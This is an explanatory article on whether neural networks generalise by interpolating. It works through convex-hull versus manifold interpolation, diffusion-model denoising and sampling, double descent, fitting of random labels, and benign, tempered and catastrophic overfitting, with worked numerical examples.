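# Memorisation and interpolation in deep generative models: do neural networks generalise by interpolating between training points?

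## What memorising, interpolating and generalising mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Some networks classify inputs, such as by labelling a photograph "cat", while others generate new photographs from random noise. People want both kinds to work on inputs outside the collection, and researchers call success on such inputs generalisation.

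A large network can fit all its training examples perfectly, including any errors in them, and many such networks still do well on new inputs. One common explanation for this is that they interpolate, filling in the space between the examples. But researchers use "interpolation" in at least three senses, and a claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Training, testing and inductive bias

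The examples that the computer uses for tuning form the training set. Researchers hold back further examples from the same source as a test set and measure generalisation on those. A loss is a number that grades one prediction against the right answer: the squared difference, say, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

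where f is the network, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its correct answer. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, a survey of the theory, contrasts this average, the empirical risk, with the expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from. Nobody can compute the expected risk, because nobody has the distribution. The test set gives an estimate of it.

Once a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, is large enough for its data, it can represent many different functions that fit every training example, and the training loss alone does not determine which one it learns. Belkin uses the term inductive bias for the properties that make some of these solutions preferable to others. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, attribute inductive bias to the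 network's architecture and the procedure that optimises it. For instance, an image network that applies the same small filter at every position is biased towards functions that treat all parts of a picture alike.

A model overfits when it learns patterns that are peculiar to the training set and misleading elsewhere, and memorisation is the extreme case. A classifier has memorised an example if it gets that example right when trained on it but wrong when retrained without it. A generator has memorised a training example if it reproduces that example.

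### Five points on a curve

The five points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) all lie on the parabola y = x².

We can first treat the five points as a prediction problem, with x as the input and y as the answer. Any curve that passes through all five has zero training error. Statisticians call this interpolation, though "exact fit" is a less confusing name. It corresponds to what Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls the strict version of generalising a function. In the flexible version, the curve may miss the points slightly if that makes its shape simpler or smoother.

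Exact fit leaves a great deal open. The function

x² + c · x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)

goes through all five points whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of them. With c = 0 the prediction at x = 1.5 is 2.25. With c = 1 it is about −1.03. The training loss is zero in both cases, and only an inductive bias towards simple or smooth curves favours the first answer over the second.

Exact fit concerns what a model does at the training points, while the other two senses concern where a new point lies. We can see both by treating each pair of coordinates as one data item with two measurements, just as a photograph is one item with thousands of pixel values.

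A convex combination of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The convex hull is the set of all such averages. For the five points it is a five-sided polygon, and (0, 1) lies inside it, halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 1). In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as a new point falling in the hull, and they warn against confusing this with zero training loss. The point (0, 1) meets this definition, but it is not on the parabola, which passes through (0, 0) instead. If all real data lie on the parabola, (0, 1) could never occur.

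The point (1.5, 2.25) lies on the parabola between the neighbours (1, 1) and (2, 4). The parabola represents a data manifold, a lower-dimensional, usually curved surface on or near which real data lie. Manifold interpolation means producing or judging a point between neighbours along that surface. Yet (1.5, 2.25) is outside the convex hull, because the edge joining its two neighbours has a height of 2.5 at x = 1.5 and no part of the hull lies below that edge. Every other new point on this parabola is also outside the hull, since the curve runs below each straight line between neighbours. A valid new data item can therefore be both an interpolation along the manifold and an extrapolation from the hull, so anyone making a claim about extrapolation has to specify the region they mean.

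Ord also describes hyperpolation, which is prediction at a point that is neither between the examples nor further along in their direction. The parabola cannot illustrate this case. It arises, for example, if all the data lie on a straight line within a plane and the query is off the line. Infinitely many surfaces then fit the data but differ at the query. Ord argues that hyperpolation is possible when the wider surface is simpler than the slice of it that contains the data, as when someone infers a cone of light from the curved patch that a lamp throws on a wall.

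If the usual assumption about images is right, they have the same geometry on a much larger scale. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* uses the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, and almost none of them look like digits. Those that do are connected, in that a slightly altered digit is still legible and a smooth series of intermediate shapes links any digit to any other. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel, however, usually produces something that is not a digit, which is the same problem as with (0, 1). The manifold hypothesis extends this description to natural data in general, and the textbook bases its explanation of why deep learning works on it. That explanation is harder to test than claims about the convex hull. A routine calculation can establish whether a photograph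 lies in the convex hull of a million others, but nobody can write down an equation for the manifold of photographs as they can for a parabola.

### The lookup table and the rule

There are two alternatives to interpolation as an account of what networks do. One is that they act as lookup tables. A table that stores the five pairs returns 4 for x = 2 and has no entry for x = 1.5. Networks can work this way. In an exercise in *Deep Learning with Python*, the reader shuffles the MNIST labels, so they bear no relation to the pictures, and trains a small network on the shuffled data. The training loss still falls, but performance on held-out pictures does not improve, because the network can only learn which label goes with each training picture.

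The lookup table becomes more useful if it responds to an unfamiliar input with the stored answer of the closest example. At x = 1.6 this nearest-neighbour method gives 4, where the parabola has 2.56, so it is crude with five points, but it works fairly well with enough data. A statistician's notebook, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), cites a classical result of Cover and Hart that, under some smoothness assumptions, the method's error is at most twice that of the best possible decision rule as the data grow without limit. The border between memorising and interpolating is therefore blurred, since a lookup table with a good measure of distance already interpolates in a loose sense.

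The other alternative is to learn the rule. Someone who has worked out that y = x² can give the value at x = 10, far from all five points. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) also use a parabola to draw this contrast in *Direct-fit to nature*. Their "ideal-fit" model recovers the equation behind the data and predicts well at any distance. Their "direct-fit" model, a flexible network with very many parameters, predicts well among the training points and fails beyond them. They argue that brains and artificial networks are both direct-fit models, and that this limits them less than one might expect, because few real queries fall outside the training data if those data are dense and varied enough. They also point out that a rule predicts well outside the sampled region only if it still holds there, which is true of the parabola by construction but may not be true of much of the world.

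A table without the nearest-neighbour repair fails on any query that falls between the stored points. Good interpolation and a correct rule give almost the same answers there and differ noticeably only far from the stored points. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it is poor evidence for whether a model is interpolating or has learned the rule.

### How a diffusion model works

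A generative model turns random noise into new samples that resemble a given dataset. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes this as transporting probability from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the distribution of the data. A diffusion model does this by removing noise in small steps.

Training begins by spoiling the data. To a clean example x the computer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

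y = x + σz,

where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. It repeats this for many examples and many values of σ, from a faint grain to noise that drowns the picture.

A network, the denoiser, then receives y and estimates x. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the clean example, which is known because training adds the noise to it. Many different clean examples could have produced the same y. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is their mean, E[x | y], weighted by their probability given y.

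This denoised mean carries more information than it seems to. Let p(y) be the probability density of the noisy data at noise level σ. The score is the gradient of log p(y), which one can picture as an arrow at every location, pointing towards more probable noisy data. No one can observe the score directly, but a short identity known as Tweedie's formula, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961), gives it in terms of the denoiser:

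score(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

The gradient of log p(y) equals the denoised mean minus the noisy input y, divided by the noise variance σ². The density p(y) is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean example x. Differentiating a bump with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². The gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so it equals the average of (x − y)/σ² over the clean examples that could have produced y, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

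Suppose the clean data consist of two of the earlier points, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), both equally common, and the noisy input is (0.5, 1). With σ = 1, the nearer point gets a weight of 73% and the other gets 27%. The denoised mean is (0.46, 1), and the horizontal part of the score is −0.04, which is a very weak pull. With σ = 0.5, the nearer point gets 98%, the mean moves to (0.96, 1), and the horizontal part of the score becomes 1.86, a strong pull towards (1, 1). The best denoiser therefore returns a blend of examples when the noise is heavy, and its output approaches a single example as the noise decreases.

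To generate a sample, the computer starts from pure noise at the highest noise level and repeats the update

y ← y + η · score(y) + √(2η) · z,

a small step of size η along the arrow plus a little fresh noise z. After a number of such steps it moves to the next lower noise level and carries on from where it stopped, until almost no noise is left. This is annealed Langevin dynamics, one of several samplers in use. Others leave out the fresh noise and follow a deterministic path with the same distribution at each noise level.

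The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why sampling needs more than one noise level. At low noise, the arrows fade in the empty regions between clusters of data, so the sampler gets stuck in the first cluster it reaches. At high noise, it moves freely but finds only coarse structure and produces blurry results. Starting with high noise and gradually lowering it lets the sampler find the broad layout before the detail.

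### Novelty and fidelity

We can judge a classifier by comparing its outputs with the right answers for test inputs, but a generator has no right answer for a given piece of noise. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore split generalisation into novelty, which means that samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity, which means that they are of good quality and follow the true data distribution. A generator needs both to be useful as a source of new data, since pure static is perfectly novel and a replayed training set has high fidelity.

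In the parabola example, a generator that returns (1, 1) is copying a training point. A generator that returns (0, 1) produces a new point, but a wrong one, because it isn't on the parabola. The point (1.5, 2.25) is new and on the parabola, but a generator that returned only that point would still lack fidelity, because fidelity depends on the whole spread of samples as well as the plausibility of each one.

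The usual measurements do not distinguish memorising from generalising. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tracked standard distances between the generated images and real ones. The distances to the training images and to the test images stayed almost equal throughout, even while a model went from making new pictures to making near-copies. The training and test images come from the same distribution and resemble each other as collections, so a generator close to one set is close to the other. The denoising loss on test images does reveal memorisation, but it is a poor guide to image quality. Marion and Wu had to measure copying separately, as the share of generated images whose similarity to some training image passed a threshold.

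A classifier can fit its training set exactly and still generalise well. Its test error may even fall again as the model grows past the point of exact fit, a pattern called double descent. A diffusion model, by contrast, has to stop short of a perfect fit to generalise. The best possible solution of its training objective is the empirical score, the exact score of the noised training set, and sampling with it reproduces the training examples. Which kind of interpolation, if any, explains generalisation in each case?

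## Double descent: test error beyond the point of exact fit

Statisticians long had good reason to expect that an exact fit would spoil a model's predictions. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training the same kind of model on each. The algebra in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* splits the average squared error on a new answer into three parts:

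noise + bias² + variance.

The noise is randomness in the answers, which no model can predict. The bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and the truth. The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next.

Small models tend to have high bias, and large models tend to have high variance. The best straight line through the five points of the parabola is the flat line y = 2, which describes the curve badly however many more points we collect from the same range. A polynomial of degree four can pass through all five points, but if the answers contain measurement errors, it fits the errors too, and a new set of measurements gives a different curve. On this account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, and the best size is at the bottom. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu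 and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the experiment that did most to challenge this view. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on the relabelled photographs without changing any settings.

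The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters, got 100% of them right, and every other network got at least 99.3%. Accuracy on test photographs was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Inception also reached 100% on the training set when it was trained on the true labels, but it scored 86% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger version of Inception fitted 95% of the random labels.

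The score of 86% came without any regularisation, the general name for measures that discourage complicated fits. It rose to 89% with weight decay (a regularisation measure that penalises large parameter values) and randomly cropped copies of the photographs. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of it cut test accuracy from 78% to 60%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In both cases, regularisation improved generalisation but was not its main cause.

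These results made a family of theoretical guarantees uninformative for such networks. The guarantees limit the gap between training and test error according to how rich a set of functions the model can represent. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best function in the set can match labels chosen by coin flips. For a network that matches them almost perfectly, the measure is close to its maximum and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the guarantees cannot be rescued by assuming that training only reaches a simple subset of the functions, because networks confined to such a subset could not have fitted the random labels.

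The experiment establishes what the networks are able to memorise, which is not the same as what they do when the labels follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. So the networks learned the pattern in the correct labels while also memorising the wrong ones. (How little harm the wrong labels can do depends on conditions that the next section covers.)

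### The second descent

Belkin and colleagues measured test error as models grew past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Their clearest case is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training only sets the N coefficients of the second layer. When many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, they chose the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares.

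On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve, then climbed to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. They found a similar curve when they trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits. The threshold there was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, because the network has to produce ten numbers, one per class, for each of the 4,000 digits.

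All the models past the threshold fit the training data equally well, so the differences between them must come from inductive bias. Belkin and colleagues propose that this bias favours smooth functions, and they use the norm to measure smoothness. A larger model contains more functions that fit the data, and the smallest-norm function among them can be smoother. For example, they fitted ten data points with random piecewise-linear features. The scaled norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother.

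A small norm can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. When they applied a wavelet filter to the images before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390. The norm may help to choose between functions built from the same features, but it is a poor guide to which features to use.

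### Training time and dataset size

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in more modern networks, including ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and Transformers (the design behind today's language models). They also generalised the threshold by defining a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Using a bigger network or training for longer raises this number. They hypothesised that test error behaves oddly when it is close to the number of training examples.

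Among ResNets of increasing width trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised, test error peaked at the width just large enough for an exact fit. When a large network was trained for many epochs, or passes through the data, its test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit its data showed no second fall, so it did best when training stopped early.

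The strangest result is that more training data can raise test error. Adding examples usually lowers the error, but it also raises the threshold, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English, some on 4,000 examples and some on 18,000. At some model sizes, the networks trained on 18,000 examples did worse, because a model well past the threshold for 4,000 examples was right at the threshold for 18,000. For models much smaller or larger than the threshold size, more data helped.

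*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) gives some support to the smoothness explanation in networks that train all their layers. It measures how sharply the output of convolutional networks changes in response to small changes in the input, as the networks train on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. In networks large enough to fit the data, this sensitivity followed a double descent over the course of training, as test error did.

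However, the peak is easy to remove. Nakkiran and colleagues saw it most strongly with noisy labels. With clean labels, it flattened to a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Stopping training at the best moment usually eliminated the peak, as their hypothesis predicts, because the network may not have fitted its training data exactly by then.

The curve was not new either. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in linear classifiers by varying the number of examples. Opper and colleagues gave a theoretical account in 1990, and Duin published very similar curves from real data in 2000. Loog and colleagues add that some methods show no peak, such as the linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from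 the nearest examples.

### Why there is a peak

Nobody has a full theory of the peak in deep networks, but linear regression has one that can be worked out exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, consider a model that predicts an answer y as a weighted sum of p features. The true answers are

y = x · β + noise,

where x is the list of features and β the list of true coefficients. The sum of the squares of β is the signal strength r², and the noise has variance s². In the simplest case the features are independent of one another and equally variable. Training uses n examples and picks the coefficients with the lowest training error, taking the smallest-norm solution if there are several. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that underlies network training, reaches this same solution if it starts from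 zero.

Let g = p/n, the number of parameters per example. As n and p grow with g held fixed, the excess error, meaning the average squared gap between the prediction and x · β, approaches

s²g/(1 − g) for g below 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1.

We can see where the second formula comes from with a single training example. If there is also a single feature, the fitted coefficient is y/x, which equals β + noise/x. When x is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies the noise. This is the threshold, with one parameter and one example. Only one coefficient fits the example exactly, so it has to absorb the noise, however large the resulting error.

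With p features and one example, the minimum-norm solution is a multiple of x. The noise contributes an error of size |noise|/|x|, where |x| is the length of the feature vector x. Since |x|² is p on average, it is rarely close to zero when p is large, so the noise adds less error. But a solution that points along x misses the part of β that points in other directions, which on average is a share 1 − 1/p of the signal strength. This gives the term r²(1 − 1/g), since g = p when n = 1. With many examples, the noise is divided by a small number when the features of some combination of the examples almost cancel out, which is common when p is close to n.

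Suppose that r² = 4 and s² = 1. The excess error is then:

| g = p/n | from missed signal | from fitted noise | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of 4. In the second descent, the error falls to a minimum of 3 at g = 2, then climbs back towards 4. A model that fits the data exactly can therefore beat one that always predicts zero, but any model with g below 0.75 has an error below 3. The example has no first descent because the formula assumes that the model has every relevant feature at every size, so small models have no bias for added features to reduce.

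The second descent can reach a lower error than the first if the data have more structure. For example, the answer may depend on features that the model lacks. Each added feature then captures more of the signal, and Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error can lie past the threshold if enough was missing to begin with. The features may instead be many noisy readings of a few hidden variables, much as thousands of pixels may depend on a few facts about a scene. Extra features then help to average out the noise, and for natural choices of the settings, the error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models.

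Ridge regression, a form of regularisation, adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, so it does not require an exact fit. With independent features, a well-chosen penalty gives lower test error than the exact fit at every value of g. When relevant features are missing, the penalised model performs best around g = 1, where the unpenalised one fails. The peak therefore comes from forcing a model of that size to fit the noise, not from the size itself. With hidden variables, however, the best penalty for a very large model shrinks to zero, and an exact fit is the best choice available.

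These results are for models with fixed features. Hastie and colleagues note that the results carry over to neural networks most directly when training barely moves the parameters from their starting values. Most useful networks learn their features during training, which could considerably change how an exact fit behaves.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

The horizontal axis of a double descent plot shows the number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that this axis combines two different things. They reran the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that did not involve neural networks, of which the decision tree experiments are the easiest to follow. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training answer in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more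 leaves. A tree can't usefully have more leaves than there are training examples, so once they reached that limit, they added more trees and averaged the trees' predictions.

Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. As the number of leaves increased, test error fell and then either rose again or levelled off. As the number of trees increased, test error fell and then levelled off. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, increasing first the leaves and then the trees. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

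Linear regression contains a similar switch, but it is implicit in the mathematics. Once the number of features, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n independent quantities. The surplus features improve the n directions used for the fit. Curth and colleagues produced test-error curves with several peaks by alternately adding directions and surplus features. Some models had a second descent without ever fitting their training data exactly.

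They also propose a better measure of complexity. Trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression all predict with a weighted sum of the training answers,

f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

The effective number of parameters is n times the average, over test inputs, of the sum of the squared weights. If a method averages the k nearest neighbours, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, all three double descent curves became U-shaped. Past the switch, adding raw parameters reduced the effective number.

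This convincingly explains why the second descent does not contradict the older statistics, but the result is less surprising than it looks because the measure is proportional to variance. For given weights, the variance of a prediction is s² times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number in the regression example is therefore n times the value in the "fitted noise" column of the table, about 10n at g = 1.1 and n/9 at g = 10. Where most of the error is variance, error is bound to rise with this measure.

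The same analysis suggests why statisticians overlooked the second descent. They often judged a method by its error on fresh answers at the original training inputs. A model that fits the training data exactly returns the old noisy answer at each of those inputs, so its average squared error is 2s², with s² from the old noise and s² from the new. This holds however smooth or jagged the model is between those inputs, so the second descent appears only when error is measured at new inputs.

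Curth and colleagues' analysis did not include deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) adapts their measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and reports that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen examples.

### Whether older theory already covers it

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to the claim that these findings require a new theory of generalisation. He points to guarantees that depend on the function a model actually learns, whatever else it could have learned. One of them holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

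expected risk ≤ training risk + Δ√[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here h is the learned function, Δ is the range of the loss, and P(h) is the probability assigned to h before seeing the data. The set of possible functions can be very large, because only the probability of the learned one enters the formula. If we assign higher probabilities to functions with shorter descriptions, the formula gives a strong guarantee for a trained network that compresses into a small file.

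These guarantees can be informative in practice. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. The guarantees are weak for a network that has memorised random labels, as they should be, because such a network does not compress well. They can also improve during the second descent, because larger networks past the threshold fit the data equally well and may compress better.

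Wilson reproduces several of the supposed mysteries using a degree-150 polynomial, with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers. The model fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple functions that still allows complicated ones.

Wilson is right that neither exact fit nor double descent is peculiar to neural networks, and Belkin and colleagues had already made the point about double descent. However, the guarantees apply to a network after it has been trained and its compressibility measured. They do not explain why training finds a compressible network, and Wilson describes why larger models tend more strongly towards compressible solutions as an open question. One of his suggested explanations is also disputed. It uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions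 in which changing the parameters sharply raises the training loss. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that this quantity tracks double descent in both linear models and deep networks. Curth and colleagues reply that in linear regression it does not fall once p exceeds n, so it cannot explain the second descent there.

### Large models

Larger language models usually perform better, but the evidence suggests that this improvement is not a second descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in the main studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that regularisation prevents it, including the kind that comes from early stopping and from the training method itself.

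Many large models may be below the threshold for an exact fit. Wilson notes that language models often have too few parameters, relative to their data, to count as overparametrised. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. For such models, the falling test error belongs to the first descent.

Recent demonstrations of the second descent come from much smaller experiments. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) compares language models that predict the next word with ones that repair corrupted passages, both trained on a very small collection of Shakespeare's text. Both kinds showed double descent, but the second needed far more epochs. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) finds double descent in simple fully connected networks, one of which began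 its second descent after about 7,000 epochs. Researchers have also studied the question in image generators, for example in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), but memorising the training data causes a different problem for those models.

### Exact fit without averaging neighbours

Double descent and the random-label experiment show that a model can fit its training data exactly and still generalise. This does not imply that the model predicts by averaging nearby examples.

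The weighted sum of training answers is not necessarily an average, because the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. With a single training example (x, y), the regression predicts −y at −x and 10y at 10x, and neither is an average of training answers. By contrast, a forest of decision trees does average the answers of training examples that it has grouped together. Belkin and colleagues found double descent with both methods, so the curve alone does not show which of them a neural network resembles.

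## When fitting noisy data exactly does little harm

If a tenth of the labels in a training set are wrong, a model that fits the set exactly gives a wrong answer at a tenth of the training points. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on how far the errors extend around those points. When they hardly extend at all, the model shows benign overfitting, which means that it fits noisy data exactly with little or no loss of accuracy on new data.

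### Wrong labels that stay local

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example, so a wrong label spreads moderately far, to every input closer to that example than to any other. With plenty of data, the nearest example to a new input is very close to it and has the same 10% chance of a wrong label, so the rule is wrong about 10% of the time.

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) analyse simplicial interpolation, a rule that better limits the harm from fitting noise. It joins the training inputs into simplices, which are shapes with d + 1 corners in d dimensions, such as triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Any query inside a simplex is a weighted average of its corners, and the rule applies the same weights to the corners' labels. It therefore fits the data exactly and predicts by averaging between training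 points.

If one corner of a d-dimensional simplex has the wrong label 1 and the others have the correct label 0, the rule predicts 1 only where the wrong corner has more than half the weight. That region is a half-size copy of the simplex, so it fills 1/2ᵈ of the volume. The nearest-neighbour rule gets about 1/d of the simplex wrong. In ten dimensions, the first rule is wrong on less than 0.1% of the simplex and the nearest-neighbour rule on about 10%.

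The same thing happens when the answers are numbers with noise of variance s². The noise variance in the prediction is again s² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for the nearest-neighbour rule. For a random point in a d-dimensional simplex, it averages 2/(d + 2), which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.02 in 98.

These figures assume that the simplices are small enough that the true answer barely changes within each one. The number of examples this requires grows very quickly with the dimension. The rule also cannot interpolate outside the convex hull of the training inputs, where Belkin and colleagues set its output to 1/2.

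With simplicial interpolation, fitting the noise still adds some error in any fixed number of dimensions. A second rule in the same paper avoids this by averaging the answers of the k nearest examples, weighting each by 1/distance^δ, with δ below d/2. As a query approaches a training point, that point's weight grows without limit and the prediction approaches its label. Slightly further away, the other neighbours have more combined weight, so the fitted function looks like a good smooth estimate with a thin spike at each noisy answer. If k grows at a suitable rate with the size of the training set, the error approaches the best possible in any number of dimensions.

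The spikes take up very little space, but they are everywhere. Belkin and colleagues prove that if every region has some label noise, then with enough data there is a misclassified point arbitrarily close to any input. They suggest that this may be why adversarial examples exist, which are inputs deliberately changed by a tiny amount so that a network misclassifies them. The proof covers any classifier that fits its training data exactly and whose error approaches the best possible, but it is doubtful that trained networks belong to that group.

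### Weak directions that absorb noise

Linear regression can't confine the effect of a noisy point to its neighbourhood, because changing one coefficient changes predictions almost everywhere. It can still fit noise with little harm to its predictions if it has enough unimportant features to absorb the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution from the previous section.

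Suppose there are 100 training examples with one strong feature of variance 1, which determines the true answer, and 10,000 irrelevant weak features of variance 0.001. The minimum-norm solution uses the strong feature to fit the pattern that the examples share, because a small coefficient on that feature has a large effect. It uses the weak features to fit what is left, which is mostly noise. Each example's vector of weak features is almost perpendicular to every other example's, so the solution can fit the noise in one example while barely changing its predictions for the rest. A new input's vector is also almost perpendicular to all 100, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction.

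In this example, the noise adds only about 2% of s² to the error. Half of that comes from estimating the strong coefficient with 100 examples and half from the weak features. The weak features also absorb some of the signal, so the strong coefficient comes out about 9% too small.

For the general case, Bartlett and colleagues rotate the features into uncorrelated directions with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

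rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions have equal variances, and both are smaller if the variances are uneven. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

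r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0, and n/R → 0, with R taken at k = k*.

The first condition requires the total variance to be small enough, relative to the variance in the strongest direction, for the fitted model to retain the signal. The second requires far fewer strong directions than examples, and the third requires far more weak directions than examples. The three ratios in the example are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01. The equal, independent features in the previous section fail the first condition, which is why the largest models there missed most of the signal.

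The last two conditions are necessary, because the error due to noise lies between two constant multiples of s²(k*/n + n/R) when k* is small compared with n, and is at least a fixed share of s² otherwise. If the variances are λₖ = 1/k², those after the first k sum to about 1/k, so rₖ is about k and k* is about bn. The number of strong directions then grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the error due to noise does not shrink to zero. If λₖ = 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), rₖ is about k ln k, and k*/n falls roughly like b/ln n. This spectrum only just meets the conditions, and the error due to noise shrinks extremely slowly, since ln n is about 14 even with a million examples.

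With infinitely many directions and a fixed spectrum, few decay rates allow benign overfitting. Variances of 1/k don't allow it either, because their sum is infinite. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. A small equal variance in every direction can then be enough, as in the example with 10,000 weak features.

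The theory also assumes that the best prediction is linear in the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm solution generally fails to reach the best linear predictor's accuracy. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their conditions do not cover neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because the features of such networks violate the theory's independence assumption.

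### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that most practical methods that fit their training data exactly are not benign. They classify each method by the test error it approaches as the training set grows without limit, while the data source, including its noise, stays fixed.

| Regime | Test error with unlimited data | Examples among methods that fit exactly |
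|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best possible | neighbour averages with unbounded weights |
| Tempered | worse than the best possible, but finite and better than guessing | nearest neighbour, simplicial interpolation |
| Catastrophic | infinite, or no better than guessing | linear regression at the interpolation threshold |

The same rule can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on one parameter. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a rule that averages all the training answers, weighting each by 1/distance^β. The rule is benign when β equals the dimension d. A larger β makes it tempered, because the closest example dominates, as in the nearest-neighbour rule. A smaller β makes it catastrophic, because the distant examples together outweigh the near ones.

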